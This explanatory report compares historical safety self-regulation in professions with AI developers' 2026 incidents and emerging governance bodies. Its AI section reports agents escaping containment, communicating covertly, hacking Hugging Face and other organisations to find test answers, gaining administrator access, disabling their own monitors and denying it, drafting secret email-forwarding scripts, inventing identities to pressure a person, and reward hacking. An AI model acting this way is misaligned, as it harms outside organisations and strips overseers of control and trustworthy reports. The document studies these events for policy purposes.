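In January 2010 Preston Brown, a graduate student at Texas Tech University, lost three fingers and injured an eye when an explosive nickel compound went off while he was grinding it. His research group had an unwritten limit of 100 milligrams a batch, but he and another student had made about 10 grams, 100 times the limit.

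In 2011 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, published a report on the Texas explosion. The board had collected preliminary information on 120 accidents in university and other research laboratories since 2001. The federal laboratory safety standard dealt mainly with toxic exposure rather than explosions, and the agency funding the research had missed the chance to set its own safety requirements.

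The remedies, such as flame-resistant coats, blast shields and written limits on quantities, were cheap and familiar, and they do not stop anybody doing chemistry. The profession also had a strong forum in the American Chemical Society, founded in 1876, which responded with guidance on safety culture and assessing hazards. The National Research Council published its own report in 2014.

But no organisation took on the job of inspecting university laboratories and penalising the unsafe ones. In 2012 the University of California's new Center for Laboratory Safety helped to survey about 2,400 scientists. About 86% thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, although nearly half had been injured in a laboratory. In 2016 a researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded. As in the earlier accidents, a junior researcher was badly hurt by a hazard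 that chemists understood well, though one accident can't prove that reform failed.

The victims' position explains much of this. Professors decide what their groups work on and how, while students and assistants do most of the dangerous handling. A student who refuses to run a reaction risks her relationship with the person who will write her references, and in a few years she will leave. The professor stays but rarely does the dangerous handling himself, so in the terms of the invented example, he bears much less than half of the loss.

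Workplace safety law did not make up for this, because it generally covers employees and not students as such, and the federal safety regulator has no authority over state employees in Texas, including Texas Tech's staff. California was stricter. Its regulator fined UCLA, and in 2011 Los Angeles prosecutors brought criminal charges against the university's governing board and Sangji's professor, Patrick Harran. The board settled by agreeing to detailed safety measures. In 2014 Harran agreed to do community service and pay $10,000 to a burns centre to have the case suspended.

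The prosecution was the strongest outside intervention in the episode. It led to binding obligations for one university system and presumably frightened professors elsewhere, but that fear fades if prosecutions are rare.

### The cases compared

The table compares all the cases on the six conditions. British radiology appears twice because its 1908 proposal for a committee failed and its 1921 proposal succeeded. The entries are rough judgements. For companies, the authority column also counts financial harm.

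| Case | Visible, traceable harm | Falls on people with authority | Forum | Hazard measurable | Work still possible | Outside force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radiology, 1908 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No committee |
| British radiology, 1921 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Lasting committee |
| Fort Detrick, from the 1940s | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong safety programme |
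| US biosafety levels, from 1984 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasting rules, enforced through funding |
| Nuclear operators, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting body with real power |
| Chemical makers, 1984 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Lasting programme, no measured gain on pollution |
| Offshore oil, 2010 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Better standards, incomplete participation |
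| University chemistry, 2008–2010 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Guidance without common enforcement |

The cases give the most support to outside force. The three with a full "yes" in that column (Fort Detrick, the biosafety levels and INPO) all had someone who could enforce the rules. Responsible Care survived without one, so outside force is apparently not necessary for an institution to last. It seems to matter more for whether the institution changes what members do. King and Lenox reach a similar conclusion and suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

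The evidence is mixed on whether lasting self-regulation depends on the injured having authority. In university chemistry, the people who were hurt had the least say, and the profession got guidance without common enforcement. But injured radiologists had plenty of authority in 1908 and did not form a committee. At Detrick, many of the infected were technicians with little say, but the army had its own reasons for keeping them healthy and could give orders. An employer with a strong interest in safety can therefore make up for the victims' lack of influence.

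The British committee of 1921 wrote its rules before there was an agreed unit of X-rays, so an institution can be founded without one. Measurement matters more later, for checking whether the rules work. Researchers could show that Responsible Care's members cleaned up no faster than non-members only because the law had forced factories to report their emissions.

Visible harm did not guarantee action in 1908 either, but action came more slowly when harm was harder to see. Microbiologists could seldom tell how they had become infected, and more than half a century passed between the first recorded laboratory infections and the first systematic surveys.

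The table can't test the other two conditions. Almost every case had a forum, and in every case the remedy allowed the work to continue, so neither condition can explain why some cases turned out better than others. A profession whose only safe option was to stop work might behave quite differently.

### The cases nobody hears about

People write histories of committees that lasted. Professions whose members were injured but never founded a safety institution are much harder to find, and leaving them out makes injury seem more likely to lead to lasting self-regulation than it is.

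Studying only occupations that created lasting institutions also distorts judgments about which conditions matter. Suppose that 100 occupations suffer serious injuries and ten of them create lasting institutions. If all ten had a professional forum, a study of those ten would make forums look decisive. But if 80 of the other 90 also had one, only one in nine occupations with a forum created a lasting institution.

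Commercial fishing is probably one of the missing cases. Skippers have complete authority over their boats and drown along with their crews, so if harm to insiders produces rules, it should do so in fishing. Yet in the United States, Congress passed the major safety law for fishing vessels in 1988, after the parents of a young man lost at sea in Alaska campaigned for it.

Barnett and King warn against the related mistake of assuming that an institution must have solved the problem it was supposedly created for because it still exists. They avoided this by measuring the harm before and after Responsible Care began. Nobody can do that for British radiology, so the best available substitute is to compare the 1921 committee with the proposal that failed in 1908.

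## What incidents have AI developers had, and who was harmed?

By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI had the most known cases. California alleges in a lawsuit that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but told the public about only 27, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI has also searched its records on a very large scale, so other companies may have similar cases that nobody has found.

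### Hugging Face

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet anyway. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but its significance was not clear to the managers who later dealt with the consequences.

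On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI's staff rebuilt it and restarted their tests, which measured how well the models could break into software. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents went looking for answers to these 198 on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data and many passwords and access keys. The break-in did not raise their scores. Many of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking software would have accepted, but they had misjudged how the software worked.

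Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion first, announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. That was quick, especially since OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose anything, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. But agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alarm.

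Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and work out what had happened from about 17,600 logged events. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safety filters on commercial AI models hindered the investigation because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own hardware instead. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for its test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

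### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. In each case, testers had given the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic contacted the three organisations but did not name them publicly, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

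Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Google confirmed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May using passwords that were easy to guess or already exposed.

The startup Irregular was running tests in all three companies' cases. Its spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A contractor's mistake may explain several of the incidents, so they are weaker evidence of separate failures at three developers than they first appear. They also show how one contractor's mistake can affect competing companies at once.

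Anthropic later disclosed two incidents of a different kind. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to steer the model away from this, even after telling it that real people were involved.

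### The notices to more than 100 organisations

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records for other victims. On 11 August it discovered that on 18 June an agent looking for figures on drug spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened some private files as well as public ones, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, but the Australian authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. He said the company had taken too long. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", apologised and set aside US$1 billion in AI credits for Australia.

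On 4 September a team of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers suspected that OpenAI had known for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that the posts had stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. This evidence is indirect, because the visitors may not have understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI then wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

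Some of the other sites harmed were very small. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The requests left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. The notices cover very different incidents. Some agents logged in with exposed passwords, while others got past a subscription barrier. OpenAI found that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on the websites of the Securities and Exchange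 Commission and the US Census Bureau but had read only public information there.

*OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) covered incidents that OpenAI published in mid-September along with plans for a disclosure framework. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet they had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also reported attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives that apparently failed, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

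### Who noticed, and how long disclosure took

| Developer and incident | When it happened | Where the direct harm fell | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, three companies | May | The three companies | Unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | By June | The wiki | Its moderators | 4 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government | OpenAI, on 11 August | 24 September |
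| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, police website | 18 July | The website | Unclear | 9 October |
| Anthropic, three organisations | By July | The three organisations | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | By August | The company | Unclear | 5 August |
| Anthropic, invented identities | Summer | A person who maintained software | Unclear | 23 October |
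| OpenAI, monitoring switched off | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | 20 October |

Only the last incident was confined to the developer. The table probably makes such incidents look rarer than they are, because if an agent damages its developer's own server, no outsider has a reason to complain and the company can repair the server without telling anyone.

The Medicare case took 98 days to become public. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, then took 30 days to tell the Australian government, which took another 14 to tell the public. Better detection would therefore have saved more time than faster reporting. Unlike a radiologist with a burned hand, who would soon notice the injury, a developer can harm a stranger and not know until it searches its logs.

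Many of the incidents made public in the autumn had happened between May and July. The announcements in September and October are therefore poor evidence that agents were escaping more often by then. Their timing was largely due to how long it took to search the records and how many outsiders had started looking for incidents.

### Damage inside the developers

The most serious known damage to a developer was to OpenAI's research systems. Besides the outage on 4 July, by 19 July agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. That access allows an agent to change or shut down almost anything on the cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or the operation of its products.

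Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". The company's account supports the claim that they had administrator control of a research cluster, which is serious, but does not show how much of OpenAI's total computing power the cluster provided.

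The best-documented case of harm to an AI developer rests mainly on OpenAI's own report, though the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of the incident. It also brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit organisations that study AI risks, but set the terms of their review. According to Fortune, those terms limited the review to roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach and left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

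In early October, two agents doing internal programming work at OpenAI disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and one of them denied it afterwards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not yet know whether the agents had followed other instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring. In November it disclosed a near miss in which another agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

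Harm to individual employees is harder to find. Meta's Muse agent reminded an employee to answer a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee had not knowingly given it access and called this an extreme privacy violation. More than two dozen internal posts described unprompted behaviour by Muse. This evidence is third-hand, since Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a Reuters review of those posts. But a Meta spokesperson did respond, calling the events isolated incidents and blaming several of them on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true.

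Nobody appears to have been physically injured in any of these cases.

### What the incidents cost the developers

The developers' losses came mostly after the incidents. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after the Hugging Face incident, which it says caused significant costs and delays. It also spent more than US$500,000 a day searching its records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*. In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

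The billion dollars for Australia is harder to count as a loss. Credits let people use OpenAI's services, so they probably cost the company less than their face value and may bring it new customers.

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the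 Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

Bonta is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he names, the penalties would total $400,000, less than a day's spending on the search. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order he seeks to change practices and his claim on profits would probably still matter more to OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

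An AI incident usually leads to a lawsuit or a cancelled release only if somebody finds out about it, whereas a radiologist's burn develops regardless. A developer can therefore reduce its losses by preventing incidents or by keeping quiet about them. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar complaint, saying that California appeared to be singling the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

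OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may discourage openness too. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and press reports suggest that they had passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. At least two of them worked on safety. Staff at Fort Detrick, by contrast, could report an exposure without fear of punishment. The cases differ in that Detrick's staff reported exposures to their employer, while the researchers reportedly went outside the company. But colleagues who see something worrying may overlook that difference and hesitate to report it even internally.

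### Carelessness or a new hazard?

Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on management. He dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes him as saying the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents".

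Much of OpenAI's own evidence supports him. The company had safeguards that would probably have helped a great deal, but did not use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that it missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

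OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, because capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through channels nobody approved and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. Some of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, and a few refused to take part, but others carried on. Weak containment explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked a company that had nothing to do with its task.

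Training may partly explain the incident. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and the model can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not intend, which OpenAI calls reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, and that the training then reinforced it. If so, OpenAI was producing the hazard as well as failing to contain it. Better containment would protect outsiders, but the next model could still learn to cheat.

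Each side benefits from its own explanation, since Bonta's case is stronger if OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and OpenAI looks less negligent if the hazard is new and every developer shares it. Both explanations can be true. X-rays were a new hazard in 1896, and an operator who tested a tube on his hand in 1910 was also careless. The important question is how many incidents ordinary care would prevent. If carelessness is most of the problem, incidents should become rare once companies apply the safeguards they already have.

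Anthropic's review found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in 47,000. The rate must have been higher among runs where the model could reach the internet, but a developer could still watch thousands of tests without seeing a break-in. Companies run so many tests that even very rare behaviour will sometimes occur.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has published the most detail about its response. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other networks, and restricted access to its models. It now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this type of training or in tests. Training now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve a restart.

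In August OpenAI said that after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot service. Monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours in total. The alert may not have been rated severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, since OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated some similar cases. Detection had improved far more than the response since July, when the agents had been inside OpenAI's systems for weeks before an alarm led anyone to stop them.

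In response to the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It added two independent blocks, each meant to prevent the same kind of access on its own. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

The evidence on staffing is mixed. OpenAI says it moved people onto security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). But OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, records that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This might make safety part of everyday research or leave nobody clearly responsible for it, and the entry is too brief to show which happened.

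Anthropic said it was changing its training to make behaviour like the false police tip less likely, and that its newer models were less prone to destructive actions than Mythos 5. The Associated Press timeline mentions no comparable changes at Google or Meta.

Outsiders also had to adapt. After the reports about Muse, Signal blocked screenshots of its app to keep AI agents from reading private messages. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called this a partial fix because agents might still get the messages from files on the device.

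## What shared rules and bodies have AI developers created so far?

By the start of December 2026, AI developers had signed several sets of voluntary commitments and agreed to share some information about dangers, but they had not founded a body that could inspect or punish its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something close to that, but it had apparently not opened. Developers' binding reporting duties come from legislators, and those duties may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

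### Rules from before the incidents

Anthropic borrowed graded precautions from biosafety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). A chess program belongs at ASL-1 because it poses no serious danger. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous knowledge but helps an attacker little more than a search engine would. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 precautions to a model for the first time, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

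Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) resemble biosafety levels only loosely. Much of what biosafety levels require was based on infections that had already happened, while Anthropic had to guess which abilities would be dangerous. A biosafety cabinet keeps the microbe in, whereas the ASL-3 precautions were mainly meant to stop thieves from copying the model and users from getting help with weapons. Those two aims have little to do with an agent that breaks out of a test.

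The original policy's one strict promise was to pause development if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. Anthropic dropped it in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The revision kept the published risk assessments, now called Risk Reports, and added a public roadmap of planned safeguards. No other company had signed the promise, so Anthropic was like a clinic that loses business when it alone takes a precaution.

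Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' oldest joint organisation, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats from attackers, and newly discovered dangerous abilities. The agreement lets a company warn its rivals about a flaw without publishing instructions for exploiting it. But these exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share.

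The incidents of 2026 suggest that such warnings could be useful. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, all members of the forum, broke into other companies during tests run by the contractor Irregular. Google's cases dated from May. If Google noticed them then, a prompt warning might have protected the others, but it is unclear when Google found out.

### A brokers' regulator for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers pay for. FINRA writes rules, examines brokers, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

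The AI body would start with less power, because developers would volunteer each model for testing, up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

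Industry would pay most of the cost, which would be high because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power and the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Hassabis proposed a board with a majority of independent members so that the companies would not control the body they funded. The board would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that start-ups and university systems would be exempt. Every other frontier model would be covered wherever it came from, but Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

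The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face announced its break-in, and he had already spent months discussing the plan with officials and other companies, so the break-in did not prompt this enthusiasm. He did call current AI-driven hacking risks "warning shots", but it is unclear whether he already knew about Gemini's own break-ins.

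By then, the developers had suffered a different kind of loss. In June the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call". British radiologists were in a similar position in 1921, when they faced a newspaper campaign against X-rays as well as the deaths of their colleagues. AI developers also had reason to fear what outsiders might do to them, and a predictable test was better for business than another sudden order.

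The break-in also exposed a gap in Hassabis's plan to test models shortly before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing its models, some of which were never meant for release. A body that first saw models 30 days before launch would have seen the ones planned for release too late and would not have seen the rest at all.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

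OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight, hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that her outlet could not independently verify them.

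The companies had first wanted federal oversight. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's report, gives the fullest account of why they didn't get it. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the draft stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

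The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. Reporting rules would have been useful in the summer, when companies took days to months to disclose what their agents had done. Press accounts of the July proposal don't mention reporting rules, so they may have been added in response to the incidents. 李 also says the Hugging Face break-in made the project more urgent.

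The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to do enough. The group also had not decided who would have to take part. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments.

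Candidates for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the research organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of those named had not yet been approached. A well-known chair could draw attention to the authority, but the authority's independence would depend more on who could dismiss the chair and who set the budget.

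No major news organisation had reported a launch by the start of December. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist was still asking developers to agree on shared norms for testing and apparently could not point to an organisation that had set any, which also suggests that the authority was not yet working. The most important question about the authority was how it would enforce its rules, and that had no public answer either. FINRA can end a broker's career, but without a law behind it, the AI authority could at most expel a company, which would be free to keep operating.

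### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories included the two companies whose chiefs had objected to the earlier draft order. They signed five days after the news of the standards authority.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four commitments. Each company should have internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, a team to oversee those controls, an outside party to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the outside party. Monitoring during training matters because several of the incidents happened then. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered outside evaluators access similar to employees', so the accord added little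 for them.

The companies' vaguer commitment to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" may matter more. It gives Meta, xAI and Nvidia a place in discussions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding among themselves. It may also help with competition law. A court could treat an agreement between rivals to develop their products more slowly like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei had said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could safely discuss pacing, and somebody has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of their products.

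The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise of regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The promise may reassure companies that the administration will not sue them, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, and a voluntary statement is weak protection against those cases. Companies could more safely agree on how to test a model than on when to release it.

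The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. On 4 October he set up a group of federal officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the appointment but complained that nobody knew whether Clayton would have authority to develop safety standards or review the most advanced models. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. American radiation limits became law this way, but they included numbers that a state legislature could copy. A legislator who copied the accord would still have to decide what counts as an adequate control.

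### The "cartel" charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who could help write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

His worry has an obvious basis. A test that costs a large company little relative to its income can be expensive for a small one, and the companies that design the test will naturally choose methods that suit their own models. An open-source developer also cannot promise to monitor every user, because people run its models on their own machines. Open-source models would therefore fail any standard that assumed such monitoring, regardless of how dangerous they were.

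Hassabis's plan partly addresses this objection with its independent majority, its seats for open-source representatives and its exemption for start-ups. The planned authority's first round also seems to put the burden on the companies that designed it, which would be unusual for a cartel. But a company like Cohere could cross the threshold later and face rules it had no say in writing. The founders would also control the threshold, since the authority would decide which models count as frontier models. Giving outsiders votes from the beginning would address the objection better than exempting them for now.

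Other critics think the companies would go too easy on themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation that may not solve the problem. The three companies can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight and did not get it. That explains why the plan has no supervisor, but the lack of one still weakens it.

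Gomez's company, Cohere, has since joined its rivals in a different agreement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and six other AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, together with Canada, France and four other countries. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Cohere's signature supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is not clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

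### A limit measured by perplexity

Most of these agreements describe procedures. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a numerical limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would choose a level of ability that none of them would exceed until they could better understand and monitor their models.

The number measures how well a model predicts text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. To score it, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

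log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Perplexity is e raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The table combines one figure from Microsoft with OpenAI's figures, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

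| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step |
| 0.819 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

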